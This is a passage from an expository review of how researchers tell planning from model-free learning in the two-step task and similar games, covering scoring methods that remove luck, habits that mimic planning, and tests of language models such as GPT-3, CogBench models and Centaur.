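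Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, trained a small language model on firm ice, where it earned an average of 0.57 per game out of a possible 1. On slippery ice it earned 0.23. A much larger model without this training earned 0.38 on firm ice and 0.09 on slippery ice. Even a perfect player sometimes slides into a hole on slippery ice, so we would need a perfect player's score on the same maps to know how much of these drops came from poor decisions.

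Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, calculated the best possible play for their own slippery maps. It reached the goal in 74.8% of 500 games, so about 75% is the best score an agent can expect on these maps. Random moves succeeded in 6.6% of games, and Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options without writing any text, succeeded in 13.4%.

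They then asked Jev for the best move at 500 fixed positions and compared its answers with the best moves, which removed luck from the result. Jev chose correctly at 83.8% of positions on firm ice and 32.0% on slippery ice. This gap doesn't establish that slippery ice hid an ability to plan, because the firm-ice score overstated Jev's planning. On firm ice, Jev always chose "down" or "right", the general direction of the goal, which was usually correct. It failed at all 34 positions where the shortest safe path began by going up or left.

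On slippery ice, a simple program that planned as if the ice were firm scored 31.2%, almost the same as Jev. A score near 32% could therefore come from a planner that wrongly treats the ice as firm or from an agent that just heads for the goal. When Deußer and colleagues listed where each move could land and with what probability, Jev's score rose to 62.4%. Jev could use consequences stated in the options but mostly failed to work them out from the rules. Planning here means working out the consequences of actions, so chance had not hidden a planning ability that Jev was using. Two other language models that also answered without written reasoning chose moves no better than random ones on slippery ice. Deußer and colleagues expect that such models would do better if they could reason before answering, so these results are weak evidence about agents that do.

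Scores also fell for agents that planned with programs written by language models. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), these programs predicted how small grid worlds behave, and the agents earned less reward in stochastic versions than in deterministic ones. As with the small model on ice, the drop alone doesn't show whether the planning got worse or the task became harder for any planner.

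### Scoring choices by their expected value

Stock B earns more than stock A 60% of the time, so judging a single purchase by its outcome would usually favour stock B, even though it is the worse choice. An evaluator can instead score each choice by its expected value, the average reward over many repetitions. Buying stock A then scores 0.9 and buying stock B scores 0.6, however the stocks perform that time.

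Deußer and colleagues had Jev play 5,000 hands of blackjack, of which it won 42.6%. A crude strategy that never risks going over 21 won the same share, and the best possible strategy won 44.0%. Telling Jev from the best strategy by wins alone would take nearly 20,000 hands from each. Scoring each decision by its exact value separated the three far more clearly. Jev made the best choice in 90.0% of its decisions, compared with 68.6% for the crude strategy, and lost about a fifth as much expected reward per decision as that strategy did. Jev's good decisions don't necessarily show planning, since it may simply know standard blackjack strategy.

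In the two-step task, the experimenter knows the flight odds and every alien's current chance of giving treasure, so scoring choices by expected value is easy. But the agent has to estimate those chances from past trips, so these scores depend on information the agent lacks. A fairer standard would be the best choice given what the agent has seen so far.

Exact values are not available in every environment. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) classifies live websites as nondeterministic partly because nobody can model their transitions fully. Heads-up no-limit poker, a two-player game with unlimited bets, is also too large for exact calculation, and luck can hide differences in skill even over long matches. In one match of 80,000 hands, professional players beat the program Claudico by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only borderline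 statistically significant.

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for such games that uses estimated values to correct the score. After each chance event, it adds the value expected before the event and subtracts the value after it. In the earlier example, ship A is worth 0.54 before take-off. A common flight to the red planet raises this to 0.6, so the correction is −0.06. A rare flight to the purple planet lowers it to 0.4, so the correction is +0.14. Over many trips the corrections average to zero, because 0.7 × (−0.06) + 0.3 × 0.14 = 0. This would hold even if the estimates of the planets' values were wrong. Poor estimates remove less luck, but they don't favour either player. The method applies the same correction to the random choices of players whose strategies are known.

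Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, used this method to score language models over 5,000 poker hands each against a strong poker program. They report that it gives the same precision as playing about ten times as many hands, while *PokerSkill* (2026) puts the figure at about thirty for the same benchmark. Even with this method, some rankings remained uncertain. Grok 4 lost 60 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, plus or minus 15, while a program that folded whenever it could not check lost 64.6, so the benchmark could not show that Grok 4 played better than that program.

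### Shared luck and longer tests

An evaluator can also give two agents the same luck by drawing one random number to decide whether the flight is common or rare and another to decide whether the planet yields treasure, then using both numbers for both agents. Programmers do this by starting each run from the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random sequence. If both agents choose the same ship, they get the same result, so luck creates no difference between their scores. Kool and colleagues used a partial version of this method when they gave all their simulated agents the same drifting reward chances.

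The table applies these remedies to the earlier comparison between an agent that always picks the better ship and one that picks at random. Each entry is the approximate number of trials per agent needed for the same 5% test to have 80% power.

| Method of comparison | Reliable flights | 70% flights |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure or nothing, separate luck | 390 | 2,450 |
| Treasure or nothing, shared luck | 70 | 480 |
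| Planets pay their exact value in points, separate luck | 8 | 90 |
| Expected value of each choice | 8 | 8 |

The formula is only a rough guide for numbers as small as eight, but it shows that shared luck cuts the number of trials needed to about a fifth. With scoring by expected value, the reliability of the flights doesn't affect that number, because rare flights shrink both the gap between the ships and the remaining variation in the scores by the same factor.

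Comparing two agents on the same environment seed works less well in long tasks, because once the agents have reached different situations, the same random numbers no longer affect them in the same way. A language model may also choose its words partly at random, and the environment's seed does not control that.

When neither remedy is available, evaluators can run more trials, but halving the margin of error takes four times as many. How practical this is depends on the model. Jev's 5,000 hands of blackjack cost 17 cents. In the benchmark by Provost and colleagues, 5,000 hands of poker with GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting cost $1,915 and took 636 hours. Ten times as many hands would have cost about $19,000.

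These remedies would make estimates of the gain from planning more precise, but they don't increase that gain, which is close to zero in the original two-step task.

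## Reading planning from choices instead of scores

Scores barely distinguish planners from model-free learners in the original two-step task, so researchers look at choices instead. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated each strategy at its best settings. The planner got treasure on 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8%. An agent that boarded ships at random and learned only which aliens to pick did not score significantly worse than either.

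### What choices show in each task

Kool and colleagues compared the choices of planners and model-free learners in both tasks. They simulated each participant twice, using the participant's own fitted settings but with w set to 0 in one simulation and 1 in the other. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature of the last trial raised or lowered the odds of repeating a choice. In the redesigned task, repeating a choice meant returning to the same planet, whichever pair of ships was on offer.

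| Effect on repeating a choice | Model-free learners (w = 0) | Planners (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original task: reward | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Original task: interaction between reward and transition | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Redesigned task: reward, when the other pair of ships comes next | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Redesigned task: extra effect of reward when the same pair returns | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Zero means no effect, and the numbers are comparable only within a task. In the original task, each strategy produces an effect that the other lacks. In the redesigned task, both strategies let a reward from one pair of ships affect the choice between the other pair. A model-free learner shows this effect even though it learns about each ship separately, because an alien that gives a large reward on one trial has often done so for several trials. By then, the learner may have reached that alien on both ship A and ship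 C and found each ship rewarding. If so, it will pick C after a good trip on A, as a planner would.

Learners that partly plan and learners that never plan both show the redesigned task's two effects. Only the sizes of the effects could distinguish them, but these also depend on how fast a learner learns and how consistently it chooses. Kool and colleagues therefore relied on the fitted w.

The simple pattern would have badly misled Kool and colleagues. After a reward, their participants returned to the same planet with the other pair of ships even less often than simulated learners with no planning at all, although the participants' median fitted w was 0.48. The researchers suggest that people forgot part of what they knew about one pair of ships while choosing between the other two. Their formula doesn't include forgetting, so the mismatch is also a reason for some caution about the fitted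 values.

### How well fitting recovers w

The earlier correlation of 0.68 between true and estimated values of w came from 200 simulated agents doing the redesigned task. Kool and colleagues also found correlations of 0.82 for the agents' learning rate, but only 0.27 for λ and 0.25 for β. Because the true values of w were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a correlation of 0.68 means that the best guess at an agent's w would typically be wrong by about 0.2. That is accurate enough to compare groups of 200 people, but too rough to classify one person whose estimate is near the middle.

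Such a test, called parameter recovery, is also limited because all 200 agents followed the formula that the researchers then fitted to them. Fitting the formula to an agent with an entirely different strategy still yields a value of w, but that value may be wrong, making a planner look model-free or an agent that never plans look like a planner.

### When existing preferences counterfeit planning

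Akam and colleagues also simulated a simplified task in which planning earns more treasure. Each ship makes its common flight 80% of the time, and each planet has a single alien. One alien gives treasure 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The planner now found treasure on 64.9% of trials, compared with 59.4% for the model-free learner. But the model-free learner's choices also showed a clear interaction between reward and transition, the usual sign of planning, although its formula does not include whether a flight was common or rare.

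The interaction came from preferences the learner had before each trip. When it strongly preferred a ship, that ship was usually the right one (the one that commonly flies to the better planet). It mostly chose the wrong ship when its preference was weak. A rare flight that ends in treasure happens on 4% of trips after a right choice (0.2 × 0.2) and on 16% after a wrong one (0.2 × 0.8). On most trips with this outcome, the learner therefore barely preferred the ship it took. It was already likely to switch ships on the next trip, and it often does, which looks like a response to the rare flight.

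This error looks like planning, but a change to the analysis can remove it. The experimenter knows which ship was right on each trial and can add this to the regression as a separate feature. When Akam and colleagues did so, the model-free learner's interaction disappeared and the planner's remained, though about a third smaller. If the chances of treasure drift instead of swapping, the added feature also has to reflect how much better the right ship was. The problem is tiny in the original task because the flights and rewards are so random. Changing the task to make planning more rewarding may therefore make the simple choice signature less trustworthy. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) likewise found in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* that fairly small design changes can make purely model-free agents produce the planning pattern.

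### Habits based on where the last reward was

Even after this correction, a second kind of agent can appear to plan when it doesn't. Akam and colleagues call it "reward-as-cue", because it uses the place and outcome of its last trip as a cue for its next choice. It follows fixed rules, taking ship A after finding treasure on the red planet or nothing on the purple planet, and ship B after finding nothing on the red planet or treasure on the purple planet.

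An agent can learn the four rules by model-free learning if it keeps separate values for the two ships after each kind of trip. It never has to predict where a ship will go, yet it switches after a rare flight with treasure and stays after a rare flight without it, as a planner tends to do. In the simplified task, the rules select the right ship on about 80% of trials and should bring treasure on about 60%, slightly more than ordinary model-free learning, so an agent has a reason to learn them.

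Researchers can detect this habit by checking how earlier trips affect the agent's choice. A planner's choice depends on several past trips, with the older ones counting less, while the reward-as-cue agent responds only to the last trip. But Akam and colleagues also built a more sophisticated agent that uses all its past rewards to estimate which planet is currently better, then takes the ship it always takes when that planet is better. It earned about as much as the planner, and its choices depended on past trips in much the same way. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by comparing formulas fitted to their choices, which took far more data than any person provides.

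Habits like these probably don't explain most findings of planning in people. An agent needs to experience many changes in the rewards to learn which cue goes with which ship, and participants in the original task do only about 200 trials, after researchers have explained how the ships fly. Habits are more likely to explain apparent planning in animals trained over thousands of trials and in people with long practice. Akam and colleagues point out that a distracting second task stops interfering with apparent planning once people have had extensive extra training, as expected if a habit had taken over.

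### Swapping the ships' destinations

To control for such habits, Akam and colleagues proposed changing where the ships usually go. If A and B swap their usual destinations from time to time, the right ship for reaching treasure on the red planet changes too, and the four fixed rules fail. A planner that tracks recent flights can adjust. A habit could still succeed, but only by combining where treasure has been with where each ship has been going.

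Swapping also exposes a strategy between habit and planning. An agent with a successor representation stores predictions of which situations will follow each action, so it doesn't need to work them out before every choice. It adapts when rewards change but not when transitions do, so changing only the rewards would not distinguish it from a planner. Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found signs of this mixed flexibility in two experiments with people.

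However, the swaps change the pattern of choices that planning produces. In the original task, people know that the odds are fixed, so a planner doesn't use single flights to judge where the ships go. When the odds can change, every flight is evidence of where the ships now go. A common flight confirms that the ship still goes where the planner wants, which is a reason to take it again whether or not there was treasure. As a result, the effect of the transition grows and the interaction between reward and transition shrinks. A researcher who looked only for the old interaction could miss planning in the version designed to rule out strategies that merely resemble it.

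In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021) gave such a task to 17 mice, which chose between two openings that led to water on the left or right. Over 230,237 trials, the interaction on the previous trial had no detectable effect on the next choice. But the mice tended to repeat a choice after a common transition. Simulated planners did the same, while simulated model-free learners hardly did. The formula that best described the mice's choices combined planning and model-free learning, with additions such as forgetting.

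The control can be too hard for people. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, randomly assigned 82 healthy volunteers to a simplified task with either fixed or changing transitions. The changing version was too complex for most of them, and even explaining its structure did not increase planning. People with a low w in that version might still plan in an easier one. The simulations in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* use a version that signals each swap with a cue, so the agent doesn't have to detect the swap. But if the cue stays visible, an agent could learn four rules for each cue, and eight rules in total are not much harder to learn than four.

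### A network that learned the planning pattern

*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) found the planning pattern in a recurrent neural network, a type of network whose internal activity carries information from one step to the next. The network trained on many episodes of ten trials each. Common flights made up 75% of trips. In each episode, one planet, picked at random at the start, gave treasure 90% of the time, and the other gave it 10% of the time.

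A model-free algorithm adjusted the network's connections to increase its reward. The researchers then froze the connections, so the network could adapt to a new episode only through its internal activity. In these tests, its choices showed the full planning pattern. Without information about its last reward, it performed no better than chance.

The training algorithm does not settle whether the network plans, which depends on how the trained network chooses. Rewarding successful choices can, in principle, produce a network that works out consequences, because doing so brings reward. In this experiment, the ships' odds were the same in every episode, so the network needed only a fixed rule linking treasure on a planet to a ship. Wang and colleagues suspect that their network works in roughly this way, and they cite Akam, Costa and Dayan for the point that such a system can imitate planning.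 They expect networks trained like this to occupy a "grey area" between the two strategies.

An agent with a fixed rule would have made the same choices, so the result isn't evidence of planning. It also doesn't show that the network could not plan, let alone that this kind of training never leads to planning. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work by Ilin and others, in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes learned to approximate dynamic programming, a standard method of planning. The variety of mazes may have mattered, since a fixed rule is of little use in a maze the network has never seen.

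A follow-up could give the network new ships in each episode and include arrangements of ships and planets in the final test that never occurred in training. It would need more than two planets, because with only two the network could memorise a rule for every arrangement. If the network used a few observed flights to reach whichever planet had just given a high reward, planning learned by trial and error would be the better explanation. The same doubt applies to language models that show the pattern, since they may have learned the rule in training.

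### Planners who misunderstand the task

Misunderstandings lead to the opposite error. For example, a planner who regards rare flights as flukes learns little from what happens on them. Suppose her learning rate is 0.8 after common flights and 0.2 after rare ones, β is 5, and each planet has one alien at 0.5 and one at 0.25, as in the earlier example. After she boards ship A and picks the better alien, her chances of boarding A again are as follows:

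| Outcome of the trip on ship A | Planner who discounts rare flights |
|---|---|
| Common flight, treasure | 69% |
| Rare flight, treasure | 45% |
| Common flight, nothing | 38% |
| Rare flight, nothing | 55% |

She repeats her choice 57% of the time after treasure and 46% of the time after nothing, averaged over the two kinds of flight. A planner who learned equally from all flights would show no such difference. The standard analysis attributes the difference to model-free learning, although she plans on every trial.

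*Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) simulated planners with these two learning rates, and others who wrongly believed that one of the ships brought bad luck and halved the value of the aliens. Both the regression and the fitted formula misclassified both kinds of planner as mixtures of planning and model-free learning. According to a blog post with almost the same title, the researchers had begun to suspect misunderstandings when reward made participants in an earlier experiment less likely to repeat a choice. Neither planning nor model-free learning could explain that effect.

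In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare addressed this problem with better instructions. They kept the original task's odds but told participants a full story, about either magic carpets or spaceships, that explained the rare transitions. The median w was 0.76 among 21 people with the carpet story and 0.79 among 24 with the spaceship story, compared with 0.39 in Daw and colleagues' study and 0.27 in Kool and colleagues'. Feher da Silva and Hare conclude that people given detailed instructions show little or no simple model-free influence.

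These are small groups, and the comparison is with other laboratories' participants, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference. A higher w is also consistent with both explanations, because a good story could correct a muddled plan or lead someone to start planning. Another of their findings favours the first explanation. In the spaceship version, the remaining effect of reward was about the same when the next trial used different symbols with the same meaning. If that effect came from model-free learning, it should have weakened, because a model-free learner ties reward to the particular symbol it chose.

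Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues provide opposing evidence. They told participants nothing about how the transitions worked, and 67 healthy volunteers began by simply repeating rewarded choices. Three formulas for planners with mistaken beliefs described these choices worse than the standard formulas did. After 900 trials, only 10 of the 67 were detectably planning. The researchers then explained the task to 41 of the other 57 and let the remaining 16 continue without an explanation. In the next session, 21 of the 41 were planning, compared with only 1 of the 16.

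Muddled planning therefore doesn't explain every model-free pattern, though it may explain much of it in people given incomplete instructions. Either way, a low w can reflect missing or mistaken knowledge in someone able to plan. Clear instructions remove much of this problem, and a test of understanding can show whether they worked. In *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women*, for example, participants completed a tutorial, a seven-question quiz and 25 practice trials before the task.

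Planning can also look model-free when people plan a whole sequence of actions at once. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) describes Dezfouli and Balleine's proposal that people never use model-free learning in such tasks and that their apparent habits are sequences that a planner selected as single units. Someone who chooses "ship A, then the left alien" as one unit may repeat it after finding treasure, even if the flight was rare. The redesigned task largely avoids this problem because it has no second choice to combine with the first.

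Even without these errors, choices can reveal less than a person has learned. In the first session of Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' experiment, the volunteers' choices showed no sign that they knew the transitions. Yet they took about 399 milliseconds to press the next key after a common transition and 514 after a rare one. They had learned what to expect, at least well enough to prepare a finger movement, before they used that knowledge to choose.

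## Language models in the two-step task

Researchers give language models the two-step task as text. The ships, aliens and odds stay the same, but the text can include information that people have to learn by playing. A pattern of choices that indicates planning in people may therefore have a different cause in a language model.

### GPT-3 and the planning pattern

Binz and Schulz had the largest version of GPT-3 play the original task 200 times, for 20 trials each. Before each choice, the model received a written record of its earlier trips, listing the ship it had boarded, the planet it had reached, the alien it had traded with, and whether it had received treasure or junk. It then named its choice without writing any reasoning first.

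GPT-3's choices showed the planning pattern. After finding treasure, it was less likely to take the same ship again if the flight had been rare rather than common (t = −6.16, where t is a difference divided by its standard error). After finding junk, it was more likely to take the same ship again if the flight had been rare (t = 2.33). Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 used a deliberate, model-based approach.

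The first difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for the second is weaker than its reported p-value of 0.01 suggests, because that value comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.02. Both tests also treat all choices as independent, although the 19 choices in each run share one growing record.

The tests' degrees of freedom, which reflect the number of observations, also give a rough estimate of GPT-3's score. They imply 1,984 choices after treasure and 1,816 after junk, so the model found treasure on about 52% of these trips, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. A model can therefore show a clear planning pattern in this task while scoring barely better than chance.

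It is less certain that the pattern came from planning, because the prompt named each ship after the planet it usually reached. GPT-3 chose between a spaceship "to planet X" and a spaceship "to planet Y". The reward-as-cue agent of Akam, Costa and Dayan needs four rules to imitate a planner, but with these names an agent needs only one. It names the planet it just visited if it found treasure there, and the other planet if it found junk. This agent shows the planning pattern without estimating how often a ship reaches its planet. One could still call this very simple planning, since the agent picks a ship by its destination, but the participants of Daw and colleagues chose between Tibetan characters and had to learn where each one led.

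GPT-3's difference was also much clearer after treasure than after junk, whereas a planner who learns equally from both would show two differences of about the same size. A habit of repeating familiar words might explain this. In an experiment with slot machines, Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 favoured options it had seen more often, which they partly attribute to its training in predicting the next word. The record of a common flight contains the chosen planet's name twice, while the record of a rare flight contains each planet's name once. Favouring frequent names would make the model stay more after common flights, which widens the difference after treasure and narrows the one after junk. Learning more from treasure than from junk would have the same effect.

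Binz and Schulz also had doubts. GPT-3 gave the intuitive but wrong answer to all three questions in a well-known test of reflection, which fits poorly with deliberate planning. It also failed to use causal knowledge in a task about substances in wine casks. They told GPT-3 in one condition that substance A produces both B and C, and in the other that B produces A, which produces C. Adding B by hand should increase C only in the second condition, but GPT-3 made the same predictions in both. They also warned that success in such classic experiments may mainly reflect how simple the experiments are.

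### Larger models and longer answers

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 35 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, two early versions of Anthropic's Claude and many open models, all now several generations old. Each model played the original task 100 times, with 20 trials per run, and the ships were again named after their destinations. The researchers measured model-based choice by the interaction between reward and transition, scaled so that random choice scored 0 and the average person scored 1.

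Larger models made more model-based choices, and GPT-4 significantly exceeded the human average. The amount of training text and the use of computer code in training made no clear difference. The evidence on size is uneven, however, because 24 of the 35 models were versions of Meta's Llama 2 and the sizes of some proprietary models were estimates. GPT-4 was listed at 1,760 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), more than five times as many as the next largest model, so it may have strongly influenced the result.

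The human average is also a modest standard, because Feher da Silva and Hare's participants, who received fuller instructions, had much higher planning weights.

The interaction depends on both the planning weight w and how closely choices follow the learner's estimates. In the earlier worked example, doubling β from 5 to 10 changes a pure planner's (w = 1) chances of taking ship A again from 62% or 38%, depending on the outcome, to 73% or 27%. This makes the interaction 89% larger with no change in w. GPT-4 may therefore have chosen more consistently than people without relying more on planning.

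Prompting also made a large difference. Coda-Forno and colleagues tried adding one of two instructions to the prompts for GPT-4, both versions of Claude, Google's PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Chain-of-thought prompting asked the model to break the problem into smaller steps and reason through each one. "Take a step back" prompting asked it to identify the key concepts and principles first, then reason from those. Across the five models, chain-of-thought prompting raised the measure of model-based choice by about 65%, and "take a step back" prompting raised it by about 119%.

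The networks were the same under every prompt, so a low value under the default prompt did not mark the limit of what they could do. There are several possible reasons for the increase:

- The models could have worked out consequences without writing, but did so only when the instruction prompted them to. The default prompt would then have hidden an ability that was ready for use.
- The models needed to write. Each word that a language model produces becomes part of its input for the next, so written reasoning can hold intermediate results, much as paper helps someone multiply two long numbers. The default prompt would then have correctly shown that the models did not plan without writing.
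- The instructions made choices more consistent without increasing the share of planning. In the worked example, doubling β had an effect of about the same size.

Fitting w and β separately would help test the third explanation. The first two are harder to tell apart, but under either one, results from a model that must answer at once are a poor guide to how an agent will behave when it can reason in writing before it acts.

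### Why good scores accompanied model-based choice

Coda-Forno and colleagues noticed that the proprietary models able to solve the two-step task were at least as model-based as people. They suggest that a good score can therefore indicate model-based choice. But they also state that planners and model-free learners earn the same average reward in this task, which would mean that planning cannot have raised the scores.

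A shared cause is more likely. Akam, Costa and Dayan showed, using an agent that boarded at random, that choosing the right aliens can earn nearly all the available extra reward in the original task. To do this, a language model has to find the relevant trips in its record and favour the aliens that have recently given treasure. A model that can do so can probably also identify the planet where it found the treasure. A model that gives the same answer whatever the record contains will score near chance and show no interaction. The link may therefore reflect whether a model uses its record. Larger models also did better across the whole benchmark, so size could explain both results.

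Some of the differences between the models' scores may also be due to chance. Each model made 2,000 trips, so its share of treasure has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, about a fifth of the gap between random choice and the planner in Akam, Costa and Dayan's simulations. Coda-Forno and colleagues also base their remark on the profiles of seven well-known models and do not test the link statistically across all 35.

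Planning might have a slightly larger advantage over model-free learning in a 20-trial game than in the 201-trial games that Kool and colleagues simulated. A planner who can tell a ship's destination from its name can use the first treasure immediately, while a model-free learner needs more trips. But the gain would still be small. When each ship reaches its usual planet on 70% of flights, always choosing the better ship brings only about 0.03 more treasures per trip than choosing ships at random, even if the agent always picks the best alien on each planet.

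### What models may already know about the task

The two-step task has been a standard experiment since 2011, so the training text of language models probably includes descriptions of it and explanations of which choices count as model-based.

Binz and Schulz raised the possibility that GPT-3 might have recalled answers to the famous puzzles in their study. It solved a classic card puzzle when the cards appeared in the usual order but failed when the order changed, as one would expect if it had recalled the answer. They then used experiments, including the two-step task, in which a program generates every trial afresh. Coda-Forno and colleagues likewise argue that such experiments reduce the risk that the answers were in a model's training data.

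New trials stop a model from recalling a particular sequence of flights and rewards, but it can still recall a strategy. A model that recognises the spaceship story might apply the published rule of switching after a rare flight with treasure. In a version comparable to the reordered cards, the ship named after planet X would usually fly to planet Y. A model that learned from its flights would adjust, while one that relied on the names or a remembered rule would keep choosing the wrong ship.

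The main risk of prior exposure to the task is that a model will appear to plan when it does not. Exposure could also hide planning if the model has memorized how people behave in the experiment and reproduces their mixture of strategies.

### The dispute over Centaur

In 2025, Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model designed to imitate people. It is a version of Llama 3.1 trained further on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, which contain more than ten million human decisions. The researchers consider it a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition and use the two-step task as one of their main examples.

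Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, dispute this interpretation. They acknowledge that Centaur predicts people's choices well, even when a story about magic carpets replaces the spaceship story used in training. When Centaur makes its own choices, it also reproduces the human range from purely model-free to purely model-based behaviour. But different mechanisms can produce the same choices, so a close match doesn't show that Centaur chooses by the same mechanism as people.

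To support this argument, they tested five general-purpose models on 300 human decisions in the two-step task. They gave each model each decision 150 times and used the share of answers that matched the person's choice as the model's probability for that choice. The score is the average negative logarithm of this probability, so lower is better. The table shows some of the scores and the typical probability that each corresponds to.

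| Predictor | Score | Typical probability of the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with the current trial's outcomes | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1, with the current trial's outcomes | 0.55 | 58% |
| Blended formula of planning and model-free learning | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without Centaur's further training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, without those outcomes | 0.669 | 51% |
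| GPT-5.1, without those outcomes | 0.688 | 50% |
| Guessing between two options | 0.693 | 50% |

The general-purpose models came close to Centaur, but they had information that the human participants lacked. They could look up a file that listed where each ship would fly on the current trial and which aliens would give treasure. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current rewards for two of the models, both did little better than guessing. The experiment therefore does not show that ordinary models can match Centaur's predictions under comparable conditions.

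Their main argument doesn't depend on this experiment. A program could perfectly predict someone who never plans, and we would learn nothing from its score about whether the program itself can plan. We likewise learn nothing from Centaur's score about whether Centaur can plan.

Da Pelo and colleagues go further and infer from Centaur's design that it lacks a mechanism for model-based choice. They argue that Centaur produces its choice probabilities in a single pass through the network, without explicitly combining flight odds with the planets' values. But Centaur's general design does not rule out an equivalent calculation in the network's internal activity. Da Pelo and colleagues also treat model-free choices as errors, although such choices barely reduce reward in the original task.

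Comparisons with brain activity don't show whether a model works out the consequences of its actions either. Centaur's internal activity predicted brain recordings from people doing the task, with correlations of up to about 0.37. Da Pelo and colleagues asked general-purpose models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions, and the patterns correlated with human recordings at up to 0.93. However, the instructions contained an example of such a pattern, and the models may largely have repeated it. The two correlations also measure different things.

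Centaur's training also makes it a poor guide to how well language models can plan. To predict someone who often chooses in a model-free way, Centaur has to give model-free choices a high probability. The amount of planning in its choices therefore reflects the people in its training data, and the underlying model may be able to plan more.

### Recent agents in a related task

*Mini-Psych-Agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash on 25 interactive psychological tasks. It tested each model with five memory arrangements, from no record of earlier rounds to a complete record. The 25 tasks include neither the original nor the redesigned two-step task. The closest equivalents are a navigation task on a ring of nine or ten stations and a task called Castle two-step.

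In Castle two-step, an agent chooses one of three doors, then one of three more, and receives a bundle of resources. The doors always lead to the same places, but a bundle's value depends on the resources' prices. Planning should help because an agent that knows where the doors lead can change its route when the prices change.

Cao and colleagues examined what happened when the goal reversed right after a rewarded round. People chose the same first door again 25% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna with three of the four kinds of memory, and DeepSeek with all four, did so 81% to 99% of the time, so these agents look strongly model-free.

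The models may still be able to plan. They ran without extended reasoning and had to return only an action. Results from older models in CogBench show that an instruction to reason first can greatly increase model-based choice.

The agents may also have lacked the knowledge they needed to plan. With a complete record, GPT-5.6 Luna opened the same first door as in the previous round 95.8% of the time during training, compared with 49.5% for a program that imitates people. An agent that rarely tries the other doors cannot know what lies behind them, so poor exploration could explain its failure to switch. GPT-3 and most of the well-known models in CogBench also explored too little in a slot-machine task. Showing an agent the contents of every door before changing the prices would remove this obstacle.

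An agent can score well on a measure of fit to human choices even when it behaves differently from people. Cao and colleagues trained a small network on people's choices in each task and used it to rate how probable an agent's choices would be for a person. In Castle two-step, GPT-5.6 Luna with a complete record received a better rating than the people themselves because the measure favours predictable choices, but a simple count of repeated doors showed how differently it behaved from them.

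None of these studies ran the same models on both the original and the redesigned two-step task, so they do not directly test whether the original design hides planning in language models. GPT-3 and GPT-4 showed the planning pattern even where planning added almost no reward, though planning may not have produced it. The original task is more likely to have hidden planning in the models that showed little of the pattern, which were mostly smaller, so a comparison of the two tasks would need to include such models.

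## Whether incentives change how much a language model plans

People plan less when planning brings no extra reward, and the usual explanation is that planning takes effort. A benchmark that gives little extra reward for planning would make language models plan less too if planning took them effort, but it is not clear that it does.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network runs once for each token, and each run takes roughly the same amount of computation, whether the model is completing a common phrase or choosing a chess move. A model that has to name a ship straight away therefore saves no computation by not planning. If its network can combine the flight odds with the aliens' recent rewards in a single run, a low payoff gives it no reason to use a simpler method.

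A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, might write 50 tokens or 5,000 before it picks a ship. The model's owner or user spends the extra time and money that longer text requires. The model doesn't get tired, so it has no direct equivalent of human effort. It may still behave as if it had one, because developers may have trained it to keep its answers short and because it learned from text by people, who often work less hard when little is at stake.

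An incentive for a language model can be points in the task, stakes stated in the prompt, or rewards during training. In the two-step task, the points are the treasure that the aliens hand over. Stated stakes are claims about what a good result will bring, such as a promise of $1,000 for finding the most treasure. Training rewards are scores that a training program uses to adjust the network, so they can affect the model's behaviour in every later test. The network normally stays the same during a test, so points and stated stakes can affect the model's choices only through the text it reads.

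### Whether models use the abilities they have

Incentives can make a model plan more only if it has ability it isn't using. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) looks for such unused ability. It defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities and resources to achieve a given goal.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a version of Blocksworld where block heights ranged from 5 to 10 cm. In one task, the agent had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It didn't know the heights, but it could measure any block as often as it liked. Each measurement was off by a random amount, typically about 10% of the block's height, and they told the agent that repeated measurements would help.

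To find out how well each model could measure, they gave it that part of the task on its own and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors of the same size to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest and noted how tall the tower really was. The average over 10,000 runs estimates the result the model would get if it measured as carefully in the full task as in the subtask. The score compares the model's actual result with this estimate:

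goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) / (result with full use of ability − result of random choices)

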